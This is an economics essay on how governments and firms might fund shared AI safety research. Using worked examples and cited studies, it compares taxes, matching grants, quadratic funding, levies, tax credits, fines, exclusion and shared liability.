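Suppose two firms have $10m each. Each divides its money between its own business and safety research that helps both firms equally. A firm's payoff is the money it keeps multiplied by the total spent on research, so it wants some of each. If the firms give *g*₁ and *g*₂, in millions of dollars, the first firm's payoff is

(10 − *g*₁) × (*g*₁ + *g*₂).

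Giving one more dollar raises this product as long as the firm keeps more than the research total. The firm therefore gives until the two amounts are equal, which happens at *g*₁ = (10 − *g*₂)/2. The second firm does the same, so each gives $3.33m and keeps $6.67m, and the research total is also $6.67m. Each payoff is 6.67 × 6.67, or about 44. If both firms gave $5m, the total would be $10m and each payoff would be 5 × 10 = 50, the highest payoff possible with equal gifts.

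Now the government taxes each firm $2m and spends the $4m on research. If both firms still gave $3.33m, each would keep only $4.67m, and the research total would rise to $10.67m. Each firm does better by cutting its gift to $1.33m. It then keeps $6.67m, as before, and the research total is also unchanged at $6.67m (4 + 1.33 + 1.33).

Economists call this fall in voluntary contributions crowding out, and here it is complete. Peter Warr proved the general result in the early 1980s. He also showed that moving money between contributors does not change the total. If the first firm had $9m and the second $11m, they would give $2.33m and $4.33m, still a total of $6.67m. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) extended the analysis to larger transfers, which can change who contributes and so change the total. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) point out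 in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* that the exact offset follows, whatever the payoff formula, whenever each contributor cares only about what it keeps and what the group supplies, and takes the others' gifts as given.

### When a tax does raise the total

A large enough levy works even in the model where a small one does nothing, because firms can undo a tax only while they have gifts left to cut. Andreoni and Bergstrom (1996), in *Do government subsidies increase the private supply of public goods*, stress that this makes the result narrow, since it fails as soon as the government takes more from any firm than that firm was giving voluntarily. If the government in the example takes $5m from each firm and spends it all on research, both firms stop giving, but the total is $10m, the efficient amount.

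Firms that gave nothing before the tax matter even more. If a third firm has $6m and the same kind of payoff, it gives nothing, because the other two already spend $6.67m on research, more than the third firm has in total. If the government taxes this firm $2m and spends the money on research, the other two each cut their gifts from $3.33m to $2.67m, and the total rises to $7.33m. Two-thirds of the tax ends up with the firms that were already giving and only a third buys more research, but the free rider now pays something.

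In the game with five developers and a common fund, nobody contributed without a policy, so a levy had no voluntary contributions to crowd out. A levy of $10m on each developer would add the full $50m to the fund. The real AI industry lies between these cases, since some developers already pay for shared research and others pay little or nothing. A levy on only the existing contributors could replace their voluntary contributions. Extending it to the other developers makes that less likely.

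A transfer can benefit even the firms that pay it. Faias and colleagues describe a case with three parties, where only one contributes to the shared good. If the other two each give the contributor $1, it spends part of the $2 on the shared good. Both payers gain if the extra supply is worth more than $1 to each of them. They have to act together, because neither would pay alone.

The result also depends on what firms know and how large they are. Barbieri and Malueg find that when contributors have private information, a dollar of public money can displace less than a dollar of private contributions, exactly a dollar, or more. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that neutrality fails if contributors take into account how their giving changes the prices of other goods. A developer large enough to push up the salaries of safety researchers might well take that effect into account.

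### Crowding out in the laboratory

In *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis* (1993), Andreoni set up conditions that favoured complete crowding out. Students played in groups of three, each with seven tokens to keep or contribute. Self-interest led to contributions of three tokens each, while the group did best when each player contributed six. In an otherwise identical version, the experimenter took two tokens from each player as a tax for the common good. If crowding out were complete, the average contribution, including the tax, would have been the same in both versions.

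Players contributed 2.78 tokens on average without the tax and 3.35 with it. The two-token tax raised contributions by only 0.57 tokens per player, so lower voluntary gifts cancelled 71.5% of it. In the last round of each four-round game, when players would not meet the same partners again, lower gifts cancelled 84%. Players in the taxed game had fewer amounts to choose from, but Andreoni ran two further versions and found that this had not caused the difference. He suggests that people enjoy giving, and give more freely when a tax prevents others from exploiting them completely.

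Weck-Hannemann and Sutter, in *An Experimental Test of the Public Goods Crowding Out Hypothesis when Taxation Is Endogenous*, repeated this experiment and added versions in which the players voted on the tax. Crowding out was almost complete in some of their results. Estimates from studies of real charitable giving are far lower. Andreoni cites 5% and 28% for government grants in general and 13% for American public radio.

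A developer's board probably doesn't enjoy giving the way a radio listener does, which suggests crowding out closer to the laboratory figure. But the board may value the publicity from a grant in the company's name, which a tax would not bring. Neither kind of study involved a handful of competing companies, so a government should expect substantial crowding out but not rely on a precise percentage.

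### Subsidising every dollar

Under a plain tax, a firm still pays a dollar for each dollar of research it funds. A subsidy lowers that price. Suppose the government refunds 50 cents of every dollar that the two firms give, and charges each a fixed tax of $2.5m to pay for the refunds. A firm now gives until the money it keeps is half the research total, which happens when each gives $5m. Each firm gets $2.5m back and pays $2.5m in tax, so the taxes exactly cover the refunds. Each keeps $5m, and the research total is $10m.

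The same policy is a matching grant, a subsidy that adds a fixed amount to every dollar a firm contributes. Here the government adds one dollar for each dollar the firm pays after the refund. If the government had instead spent the same $2.5m tax from each firm directly on research, total funding would not have changed, because each firm was voluntarily giving $3.33m and could have cut that by the full amount of the tax.

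If the government promises to spend any unused tax revenue on research, the subsidy has no effect and the total falls back to $6.67m. A firm that gives a dollar less then saves 50 cents, and the government puts the 50 cents it saves in refunds into research. The research total drops by only 50 cents, so the firm again gives up one dollar of its own for each dollar it adds to research. Andreoni and Bergstrom confirm that firms can cancel the effect of such a scheme as long as the tax does not exceed what they gave before.

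In the version Andreoni and Bergstrom prefer, the government spends nothing on the good directly and adjusts taxes to cover the refunds. Each firm pays a fixed share of the cost of the refunds. With two firms, equal shares and a 50% refund, each dollar a firm gives adds 25 cents to its own tax bill, so giving a dollar costs it 75 cents after the refund, and the total reaches $8m. Andreoni and Bergstrom prove that a higher subsidy always increases supply under this rule, provided that richer firms would want both more research and more money left over. If *β* is the share of each gift that the government refunds, the total in this example is 20/(3 − *β*). It reaches $9.5m with a 90% refund and approaches $10m only as the refund approaches the whole gift.

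| Policy | Each firm gives | Research total |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.33m | $6.67m |
| $2m tax on each firm, spent on research | $1.33m | $6.67m |
| $5m tax on each firm, spent on research | $0 | $10m |
| 50% refund, fixed taxes | $5m | $10m |
| 50% refund, firms share the actual cost | $4m | $8m |
| 50% refund, $2.5m taxes, unused revenue spent on research | $1.67m | $6.67m |

In the five-developer game, each dollar contributed returns 40 cents to the developer that gives it, so the government must refund at least 60 cents to make giving worthwhile. If all five contributed their $10m, the government would pay $30m in refunds, which it could raise with a fixed tax of $6m on each. Every developer would finish with $20m. If each developer instead paid a fifth of the actual refunds, the minimum refund would rise to 75 cents, because a developer's own contribution would add to its tax.

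At exactly 60 cents a developer has no reason to prefer either choice, so a real scheme needs a margin. It also needs an estimate of how much developers gain from shared research, which they have reason to understate. A cautious government could begin with a small match. According to Faias and colleagues, Liu showed in 2019 that small matching grants make everybody better off if all parties already contribute, and may do so even if some do not.

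Andreoni and Bergstrom also consider firms that announce in advance how their gifts will depend on other firms' gifts. Such firms could coordinate to undo even a well-designed subsidy, although that is only one of several possible equilibria. A government can avoid this round of announcements when firms decide only once. Andreoni and Bergstrom admit some doubt about gifts that recur over many years, and this doubt applies to AI developers, who can watch each other's spending every year.

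### Rewarding firms that give more than average

A government can move money between the firms instead of paying refunds from the treasury. Falkinger (1996), in *Efficient private provision of public goods by rewarding deviations from average*, proposed paying those who contribute more than the average in proportion to the difference, and charging those who contribute less at the same rate. At the right rate, each firm's best choice is to contribute the efficient amount, even if firms understand exactly where the money comes from.

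In the two-firm example, the right rate is 50 cents for every dollar of difference between the gifts, paid by the firm that gives less to the firm that gives more. Each firm then gives $5m, and no transfer takes place because the gifts are equal. For the five developers, the rate could be 80 cents per dollar above or below the average gift. If four give $10m and one gives nothing, the average is $8m. The free rider pays 0.8 × $8m = $6.4m, and each of the four receives 0.8 × $2m = $1.6m. The free rider finishes with $19.6m instead of $26m, which is less than the $20m it would have had by contributing.

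Payments and charges always cancel, so the government needs no budget for the scheme. The transfers are the same as under a subsidy whose cost all firms share equally, so the minimum rate for five developers is again 75 cents. *A Simple Mechanism for the Efficient Private Provision of Public Goods* reports an experiment in which the scheme immediately produced large gains in efficiency.

The rule would need some adjustment for AI companies of very different sizes. A start-up with $20m of revenue would fall below the industry average even if it gave half its income, and would have to pay much larger companies. The government could compare contributions as a share of revenue instead. It would still need the power to collect from firms below the average, and those firms would certainly call the charge a fine.

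### Pledges that bind only if enough firms join

An assurance contract needs no tax. Each firm pledges money and gets it back if total pledges fall short of a stated target. Suppose the five developers are each asked to pledge $10m towards a $50m research programme that will go ahead only if all five sign. A developer that refuses stops the programme from going ahead and keeps its $10m, whereas signing gives it $20m if the others sign and costs it nothing if they don't.

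The economist Alex Tabarrok added a bonus that signatories receive if the target is missed. An organiser who offered each signatory $500,000 in that event would give every developer a positive reason to sign, whatever it expected the others to do. If all five sign, the organiser pays no bonus.

The weakness of an assurance contract is that its threat to cancel may not be credible. If four developers sign and the fifth refuses, the four could still put in $40m and finish with $16m each, instead of the $10m each would have if they cancelled. The fifth can foresee this and hold out for $26m. Assurance contracts are therefore most convincing for projects that fail below a certain size, such as a shared computing facility, and weaker for general research, where $40m buys nearly as much as $50m. Setting the target at $40m from the start does not help, because each developer would then hope to be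 the one whose contribution isn't needed.

### Quadratic funding and collusion

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes combining a compulsory charge with a matching grant for AI safety research. Developers that train models above a set scale would have to join a government insurance scheme against disasters too large for private insurers. They would pay a fee for each training run, based on how much risk experts, including the developers, attributed to it in a survey. The government would use the revenue to match developers' gifts to research projects through quadratic funding, a formula that Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed in 2019.

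Under this formula, a project that receives gifts *c*₁ to *cₙ* ends up with total funding of

*F* = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*cₙ*)².

If only one developer contributes, giving $5m, the project gets $5m and no match. If five developers give $1m each, it gets (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $25m, of which $20m is public money. The formula uses the number of separate supporters as evidence of how widely useful the project is.

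It also corrects the incentive to give. When all five developers give equally, one more dollar from any of them adds $5 to the project's funding. In the earlier example, the test suite's efficient size is $50m, at which a further dollar of funding is worth 20 cents to each developer. A developer that gives another dollar at that point gets 5 × 20 cents = $1 of benefit, so it has no reason to give more or less. Each developer gives $2m, the match adds $40m, and the suite reaches its efficient size without the government asking developers what they think it is worth.

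Developers can exploit the larger match for many small gifts by splitting or trading their donations. A developer that passed $5m in equal shares through five apparently independent donors would turn it into $25m. Two developers could also fund each other's projects. If each gives $2m to its own favourite project, each project gets $2m. If each instead gives $1m to both projects, each project gets (1 + 1)² = $4m, and the public has contributed $4m in total to work the developers had already chosen.

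Trout mentions both problems and says the programme will need basic defences. False identities should be fairly easy to catch among a few large companies, though a developer could still work through institutes it funds. Collusion looks harder to prevent, because the same few companies talk regularly and can present a swap as a shared research interest. For the risk survey, Trout suggests heavy fines for collusion and rewards for whistleblowers, and a funding scheme could use both. It could also limit the match on any one project or reduce it for donors that repeatedly support the same projects, but either change would weaken the incentive that made the formula attractive. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more empirical testing.

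### Australia's rural research levies

Australian farmers have paid a compulsory levy that the government matches for more than three decades. The money funds fifteen rural research and development corporations, each covering an industry such as grains, wool or fisheries. They pay for research that any producer can use but that a single farmer has little reason to do alone, such as breeding a better wheat variety.

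Growers start the process through an industry body, which proposes a levy, explains why voluntary payment would not work, and consults those who would pay, usually through a ballot. If the body shows the government that a majority supports the levy, the government writes the rate into law. Every grower then pays, including those who voted against it. Merchants and processors normally deduct the money when they buy the crop and pass it to the agriculture department, so growers have little opportunity to avoid it. Grain growers pay about 1% of the value of what they sell. Wool growers vote regularly on their rate, and those who have paid more get more votes. In 2018 they cut the rate from 2% to 1.5%.

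The national government matches what a corporation spends on eligible research, dollar for dollar, up to 0.5% of the value of the industry's output. For an industry with output of $1bn, a 0.5% levy raises $5m and the match brings the total to $10m. A 1% levy raises $10m, but the match stays at $5m, so the total is $15m. The first half per cent therefore costs growers 50 cents per dollar of research, and the second costs them the full dollar. For an industry already above the cap, the match no longer lowers the price of additional research. It works like a fixed gift, and growers can respond by voting for a lower levy.

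In 2010 the corporations' joint council reported that, in a sample of projects, each dollar invested would return around $10 over 25 years. A high return shows that the research was worth doing, but not that growers needed public money to do it. The Productivity Commission, the Australian government's independent economic adviser, reviewed the system in 2011 and concluded that part of the subsidy went to research profitable enough that growers would have paid for it themselves. It recommended halving the cap over ten years and adding a smaller subsidy of 20 cents per dollar, with no upper limit, for contributions above the cap. The government kept the existing match.

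The commission's proposal follows the logic of the two-firm example by paying less for what growers would do anyway and more for each additional dollar they spend. The review was favorable to the levy itself, since it makes everyone who benefits pay and lets them judge whether the research is worth the price.

AI developers would find it harder than wheat growers to agree on a levy. Thousands of growers sell into a world market, so one grower's lower costs do little harm to a neighbor. Five developers compete for the same customers, and a vote weighted by size could give one or two of them a veto. Collecting the levy should be easier, because a government can charge a few companies on revenue or, as Trout proposes, on training runs.

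### What donors currently pay

No comparable levy supports shared AI safety work, which depends on grants from governments, companies and foundations. Three of the better-known funds are:

| Fund | What it supports | Announced money | Main donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Alignment Project | Research on keeping advanced AI under human control | £27m by February 2026 | UK government bodies, OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and Canadian partners |
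| AI Safety Fund | Independent research on testing and reducing risks from advanced models | More than $10m since October 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropists |
| ROOST | Free software that helps online services detect abuse | More than $27m for its first four years, from 2025 | Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox and foundations |

The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15m. OpenAI later added £5.6m, and in February 2026 the institute announced awards to about 60 projects in eight countries. Some recipients also get cloud computing from Amazon. The AI Safety Fund belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers that took over the fund's administration in 2025. ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a non-profit that maintains moderation software for anyone to use, including small companies that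 could not build their own.

The announced money for all three comes to well under $100m over several years, and a single large developer can spend more than that on one training run. None of the three offers a fixed match for each dollar a company gives, so companies still bear the full cost of their contributions.

The Alignment Project's growth from £15m to £27m suggests that public money does not have to displace private gifts. A government that contributes first can make giving easier by vouching for a fund and organising project selection. Andreoni mentions an earlier experiment in which one party's larger contribution encouraged others to give. But the project's funding would have grown by the same amount if OpenAI had moved money from another research budget, and the published totals do not show whether it did.

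### Tax credits for safety research

A government can also subsidise research inside companies. In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) argues for a tax credit on developers' safety research. He and the tax scholar Mirit Eyal set out the credit in a companion paper. Arbel's precedent is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave American drug companies a tax credit for testing treatments for rare diseases. Hundreds of such treatments won approval in the following decades.

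Arbel supports a credit even though leading AI developers have plenty of capital, because it would change how a research director allocates the next team of engineers or group of processors. His example is OpenAI, which publicly promised a safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured and, by his account, gave it 1% to 2%.

The credit would not automatically create shared infrastructure, because a company could claim it for methods it keeps secret. To spread such methods, Arbel suggests patent rules that would require inventors to license them at moderate prices. Making publication a condition of the credit would be simpler. Arbel also proposes a tax reduction for customers who buy certified systems, but this would reward compliance in a firm's own products and do little for shared tools.

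The most serious practical difficulty is that companies could relabel a good deal of ordinary reliability engineering as safety research. Arbel and Eyal propose attestations and audits. Arbel also thinks that developers would gain little by diverting a modest safety subsidy to capabilities work, on which they already spend heavily. But a company could claim the subsidy without diverting any money, by renaming a project its engineers are already working on.

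Firms appear to relabel other spending as research to qualify for broader research incentives. Zhao Chen and colleagues studied a Chinese programme that cut taxes for companies whose research spending passed a threshold, and estimated in 2021 that relabelling accounted for 24% of the research spending companies reported. The programme still produced some new research. The temptation to relabel would probably be greater in AI safety, where even specialists disagree about which work qualifies.

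A credit can also waste money when developers claim it honestly. Suppose a developer would spend $100m on safety research without any credit, and a 25% credit persuades it to spend $120m. The government pays $30m for $20m of additional research. If it gives the credit only on spending above a $100m baseline, it pays $5m for the same result. But if the government sets the baseline at the average of the previous three years' spending, an extra dollar this year earns 25 cents now and raises each of the next three baselines by a third of a dollar. The developer loses about 8 cents of credit in each of those years, or 25 cents in total, so it gains only from the delay. A baseline fixed in advance avoids this problem but gradually goes out of date.

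Matching developers' gifts to an independent fund would make it much harder for them to relabel other spending as safety research, since auditors can see the money leave the company and the fund decides what counts as research. A developer could still cut its internal safety budget by the amount of the gift, but publishing the funded research would at least make it available to everyone.

When a fund relies on voluntary gifts, a research team hoping for a renewed grant may hesitate to publish results that embarrass a donor, and a company can stop giving after a bad year or a change of management. This objection is stronger for a fund run by the donors' own association than for one where a public body selects the projects. Multi-year commitments and independent selection reduce the pressure to please donors but don't remove it.

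A compulsory levy protects researchers better because no single firm can withdraw. But wool growers cut research income by voting for a lower rate, so payers who control the levy can still put pressure on those who spend it. Researchers would be less exposed if the rate were fixed for several years and people not appointed by the developers chose the projects, but developers would then have less reason to support the levy.

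## Fining or excluding firms that do not contribute

A compulsory levy needs a penalty for nonpayment, because developers will otherwise treat it as voluntary. The penalty must exceed what a developer gains by not paying, and must be larger still if the developer has a good chance of avoiding it.

### The smallest fine that works

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treats breaking a rule as an ordinary economic choice. People do it when they expect to gain more from it than from their other options. Suppose a firm gains *g* by withholding its contribution, the authority catches it with probability *p*, and the fine is *F*. On average the firm pays *p* × *F* for withholding, so the fine deters it if

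*F* > *g* / *p*.

In the five-developer game, *g* is the $6m that a developer gains by withholding its $10m. Any fine above $6m is enough to deter this if the authority always catches the developer, but the fine must exceed $30m if the authority catches it one time in five.

In *law, public enforcement of*, Polinsky and Shavell (2008) base the fine on the harm done instead of the offender's gain, and divide the harm by the probability of detection. If one developer withholds $10m, the other four lose $4m each, so the harm is $16m.

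| Chance that the authority catches the firm | Fine must exceed | Fine based on harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $6m | $16m |
| 50% | $12m | $32m |
| 20% | $30m | $80m |

A fine equal to the harm done to other developers is safer when the authority doesn't know what each firm gains by withholding its contribution. If a developer gains $8m by withholding and the others lose $16m, a $7m fine would not stop it. A $16m fine would, while still letting a developer choose the fine if contributing would ruin it.

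Polinsky and Shavell explain that inspecting rarely and fining heavily saves enforcement costs without weakening deterrence, but only if the offender can pay the fine. In the game, a free rider finishes with $26m when the other four contribute, so it could not pay a $30m fine. No fine it can afford will deter it unless the chance of detection is above 23%.

An auditor can see whether a cash contribution arrived, so should almost always catch a missed payment. Contributions in kind are harder to check. If developers promise to share reports of serious incidents and a company withholds one, outsiders may never find out, and a one-in-five chance of detection could be optimistic.

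Mistakes raise the required fine further. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2017), in *Carrots vs. Sticks*, show that if the authority wrongly fines a contributor with probability *ε*₁ and wrongly clears a free rider with probability *ε*₂, whenever it checks one, the smallest effective fine becomes

*g* / (*p* × (1 − *ε*₁ − *ε*₂)).

With checks on one firm in five and both error rates at 10%, the minimum fine rises from $30m to $37.5m. Even a developer that contributes in full can then expect to pay $0.75m a year in wrongful fines.

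### Fines and subsidies of equal size

A $100 fine for refusing and a $100 reward for agreeing give a firm the same reason to agree, so Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest compare how often the authority will have to apply each one. The authority pays a reward whenever a firm complies and collects a fine whenever a firm does not. If applying either costs the same and the authority makes no mistakes, rewards are cheaper when fewer than half of the firms will comply, and fines are cheaper when more than half will.

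The volunteer's dilemma favors rewards over fines, because the industry needs only one of the five developers to build the test suite. A $20m fine on each developer that abstains leads to the same choices as the earlier $20m subsidy for each builder. But the government would pay an average of $33m in subsidies, compared with collecting an average of $67m in fines. Four-fifths of the fines would come from developers whose help was unnecessary because another firm had built the suite.

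The subsidy is cheaper for society because each transfer costs something to administer. Leshem and Tabbach (2016), in *Solving the Volunteer's Dilemma*, find that rewards lead to a lower total cost than punishments for nearly any number of players and nearly any ratio of cost to harm. That total includes the cost of helping, the harm when nobody helps and the cost of moving the money.

Developers also do better under the subsidy, averaging $80m each compared with $60m under the fine. The fine leaves their average the same as with no policy, because the government takes the whole gain from better coordination.

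In the common fund, all five developers should contribute, so the comparison reverses. If the authority always catches free riders and fines them $7m each, everyone contributes, the fund reaches $50m, and the authority never has to collect a fine. The smallest effective subsidy, 60 cents per dollar, costs $30m each time the game is played.

A regulator with a small budget can also use the same threat on several firms in turn. De Geest (2010), in *Carrots, Sticks, and the Multiplication Effect*, points out that a promised reward has to be paid each time someone complies, while a threat that people obey costs nothing and can be repeated. A regulator that can afford to sue only one developer can announce the order in which it will check all five. The first pays to avoid being sued, so the regulator still has the money to threaten the second, and so on.

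Five developers could defeat this by all refusing to pay at once, because the regulator could sue only one. In the game they have no reason to refuse, since each would finish with about $10m instead of $20m. They would have a reason if the levy paid for something that protected the public but was worth little to the industry. A regulator collecting such a levy therefore needs enough money to sue every developer.

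The fine needs only a small budget, but the industry will lobby for the subsidy instead, because each developer finishes with $26m if taxpayers fund the 60-cent subsidy and $20m under the fine. Developers may not all oppose the fine, however. A developer that expects nobody to contribute without a penalty gains $10m from a fine that binds everyone, while one that expects the other four to contribute anyway loses $6m. Firms that are already free riding should therefore resist the fine most strongly.

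Some contributions are also too hard to specify to enforce with a fine. A government can fine a developer for failing to pay $10m or file a report, but it cannot sensibly fine one for failing to discover a new way of interpreting models. It doesn't know which developer could make the discovery, and a fine would punish those that tried and failed. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest argue that rewards are preferable when the authority does not know what it can reasonably expect of each person. Their argument favors prizes and grants for research, and penalties for unpaid dues.

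### When fines drive firms away

An AI developer might also escape a fine by moving abroad, withholding its products from a market, or keeping its models just below the size at which the rules apply.

Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov (2020), in *Unexpected Effects of Expected Sanctions*, show that a higher fine can then reduce the number of firms that comply. Their example can be restated for 100 firms, with being in the industry worth $15m to each of 20 large firms and $5m to each of 80 small ones. Firms' costs of contributing are spread evenly from zero to $10m. The authority inspects every firm but reaches the wrong conclusion a quarter of the time.

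| Policy | Firms that contribute | Firms that stay and don't contribute | Firms that leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10m fine | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| $20m fine | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| $10m reward | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Being in the industry is worth $5m to a small firm. With a $10m fine, a small firm that contributes still expects to lose $2.5m to mistaken fines, so it stays only if contributing costs less than the remaining $2.5m. Doubling the fine raises the expected loss to $5m, and every small firm leaves. The large firms all now contribute because they would lose too much by leaving, but total contributions fall because most firms are small.

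The reward keeps every firm in the industry, but half of them don't contribute and hope the authority will pay them by mistake. Generous subsidies for loosely defined safety work could attract similar claims.

The leading AI developers resemble the large firms in this example. They earn too much in major markets to leave over a modest levy, so a fine would mostly lead them to pay. Start-ups and academic groups that release models have less reason to stay. Exempting them costs the fund little and removes most of the risk that developers leave, but it gives a developer just below the exemption threshold a reason not to grow past it.

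### Denying access to free riders

Contributors can refuse to share what they have built with a free rider instead of fining it. This turns a public good into a club good. In the five-developer game, an excluded developer keeps its $10m and receives nothing from the fund. It would have $12m if it joined two other contributors, and $20m if it joined all four. Once two developers have committed, each of the others therefore does better by contributing.

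Exclusion therefore fixes the problem with the earlier three-firm pact, which left outsiders better off than members. If only members can use the infrastructure, an outsider has $10m but would have $16m if it joined. But the threat of exclusion does not get the pact started, because a developer that expects at most one other developer to contribute still prefers to keep its money.

Excluding a firm doesn't require a court to collect a fine, but it is wasteful whenever the threat of exclusion fails to make the firm contribute. Suppose four developers have contributed and the fifth refuses. Excluding the fifth destroys $16m of benefit and saves the others almost nothing. A $7m fine would transfer $7m to the treasury and let the fifth developer keep using the tools.

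Excluding a firm from shared safety tools can harm the contributors themselves. Suppose an accident at any one developer hurts them all, so everyone's safety is only as high as that of the least safe developer. If four developers have a safety level of 10 and a common test suite would raise the fifth from 2 to 7, excluding the fifth leaves all five at 2 instead of 7. A careless developer that knows the contributors would regret excluding it can refuse to pay and wait for them to give it access anyway.

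Contributors can penalize free riders without withholding safety tools from them. They could deny a free rider a vote on what the fund builds next, or the right to advertise its membership. A government could refuse it public contracts. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that private bodies overseen by government certify developers that volunteer, and that this certification protect them from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. A developer that stays out would not get this protection but could still use every public safety tool.

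Ball's proposal rewards a developer for meeting a certifier's standards, so it would support a duty to contribute only if certification also required payment into a common fund. Protection from lawsuits also removes one reason for developers to prevent misuse. Withholding a vote or a logo would do less harm, but either may be worth less to a developer than the $6m it saves by free riding.

Complete exclusion is also difficult to maintain. Rivals can copy or reverse-engineer many safety tools after release (Friedman 2025, *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*). Contributors can more easily control access to services that need continuing work, such as fresh test questions or warnings about new attacks. But a careless developer needs current warnings, and that need is the best reason to share them with it even if it doesn't contribute.

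### Who pays to punish

Punishing a free rider means investigating it, arguing with its lawyers and risking its retaliation. Suppose this costs $6m and is certain to make the fifth developer contribute its $10m. The other four would gain $4m each, or $16m in total, so they would benefit as a group. But a single developer would spend $6m to gain $4m, so none acts alone. Leaving others to bear the cost of punishment is called second-order free riding.

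Cheaper enforcement doesn't fully solve this. If enforcement cost $3m, any one of the four would gain by acting, but they would then be in a volunteer's dilemma, and the earlier formula gives a 68% chance that none of them acts.

The developers could set up an independent office with staff paid to pursue free riders, so that no firm has to volunteer to do it. Its budget of $6m a year would come from dues of $1.2m per developer. The firms should pay their dues before anyone has broken a rule, because after a violation each has a new reason to let the others pay.

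A developer might also refuse to pay the dues, so the office has to fine unpaid dues as well as unpaid contributions. In the game, a developer that withholds both, $11.2m in total, gains $7.2m after subtracting the benefit it loses from the fund. An $8m fine is therefore enough to enforce both obligations if detection is certain. If a court or government will make firms pay the office's fines, no other body is needed to punish firms that don't pay for enforcement.

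Fixed funding for the office is safer than letting it keep the fines. If it relied on fines, it would have no income once it deterred everyone, and its need for income would give it a reason to find violations that did not occur. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest warn of the same temptation for any authority that profits from a penalty.

The small number of developers should make enforcement cheaper. Becker applied his theory to competing firms that secretly agree to keep prices high and must catch any member that undercuts the rest. Catching cheats usually costs more when there are more firms, which helps explain why such agreements are easier to sustain in industries with few firms. But an office that can discipline developers over safety dues could also help them fix prices. A public authority would avoid that danger, and it can demand documents that rivals could not.

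### Starting with small penalties

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared forests, pastures and irrigation systems for generations, often without much help from the state. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she found that they usually punished a first offence lightly and raised the penalty for serious or repeated offences, a system she called graduated sanctions. In some Japanese villages, people who broke the rules on common land might give the patrol a little cash or saké, but repeated offences could lose them their right to use the land.

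Fines that rise with each offence can deter repeat offences even if the first fine is smaller than the deterrence formula requires. Suppose the fines for withholding $10m are $2m for a first offence, $8m for a second and $20m for a third, with certain detection. A developer would still gain $4m from its first offence but lose $2m from its second, so it could profit only once, as long as the authority never cleared its record. With a small first fine, a developer that missed a deadline by mistake, or that the authority accused wrongly, pays $2m instead of $7m.

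Ostrom thought light penalties worked because most users were willing to follow the rules if others did. A small fine shows the offender that someone noticed and reassures everyone else that they are not being exploited. It also takes little effort to impose, so monitors are more likely to impose it. Irrigators often watched each other with almost no effort, since a farmer waiting for water could see whether the neighbor before him took too long.

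Penalties can also rise with the size of the shortfall. Under a flat $7m fine, a developer that can afford only $8m of its $10m contribution will give nothing, since it pays the same fine either way. If the fine is instead 70 cents per missing dollar, the developer pays $1.4m if it gives $8m and $7m if it gives nothing, so it gives the $8m. Polinsky and Shavell call this marginal deterrence.

Like Ostrom's villagers, AI developers are few and expect to deal with each other for years. But they cannot easily check what happens inside one another's companies, and a developer can gain far more from a new model than a villager could from an extra hour of water. Graduated fines are therefore better suited to enforcing recurring dues than to influencing a single decision worth billions.

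### Penalising the whole group

An authority that cannot tell who withheld a contribution can penalise everyone when the total falls short. In the five-developer game, suppose the authority fines each developer $7m if the fund holds less than $50m. If the other four contribute, the fifth would gain $6m by withholding but pay the $7m fine, so it contributes. But if it expects another developer to withhold, it will be fined either way, and contributing would leave it $6m worse off. The same penalty can therefore lead all five to contribute or none.

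Charging each developer 70 cents for every dollar missing from the fund fixes this, because each dollar contributed then earns the contributor 40 cents in benefits and saves it 70 cents in charges, whatever the others do. But the charge is unfair to contributors if one developer still refuses. The other four each pay $7m in charges and finish with $9m, less than they would have had with no fund.

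That unfairness also gives them a reason to act against the free rider, which now costs each of them $11m in charges and lost benefit instead of $4m. Any one of them would now gain by paying for a $6m enforcement action alone. But each may still wait for another to do it, and if they decide separately, there is a 45% chance that nobody does.

When only one developer has to build a test suite, a group penalty works better than individual fines. The government could fine all five developers $100m each if no suite exists by a deadline. If they decide without talking to each other, this affects their choices in the same way as a $20m fine on each developer that abstains. If they agree on a builder, nobody pays a fine under the group penalty, but the other four would still pay $80m in total under individual fines.

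### Sharing liability for disasters

Friedman proposes that if one developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the others would have to cover the rest. Each would pay in proportion to its riskiness, which a formula would estimate from figures such as its computing power and AI revenue. He bases this on the American state funds that pay claims when an insurer fails, and on the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which charges banks according to risk.

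The proposal addresses the judgment-proof problem, in which a firm ignores damage that it could never pay for. Suppose each of five similar developers can pay $50bn, and one causes a $200bn disaster. Ordinary liability would leave $150bn of the victims' losses uncompensated, while Friedman's rule would make the other four developers cover that amount by paying $37.5bn each.

Suppose one developer could spend $120m on a safety method that lowers the yearly chance of such a disaster by 1 in 1,000 at any company that uses it. Under ordinary liability, the method saves the developer an expected $50m, less than the method costs. With shared liability, giving the method to all four rivals saves the developer another $150m, because their disasters would cost it money too. Friedman therefore argues that developing and sharing safety tools would be in every firm's interest.

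But the other developers would also save $200m each, and each would prefer that somebody else spent the $120m. Shared liability gives the industry a reason to prevent damage it used to leave to the public, but it doesn't determine who should act. Mutual policing has the same problem. If inspecting one developer costs $100m a year and lowers its chance of disaster by 1 in 1,000, the four others save $37.5m each. The inspection is worth $150m to them together, but none would pay for it alone.

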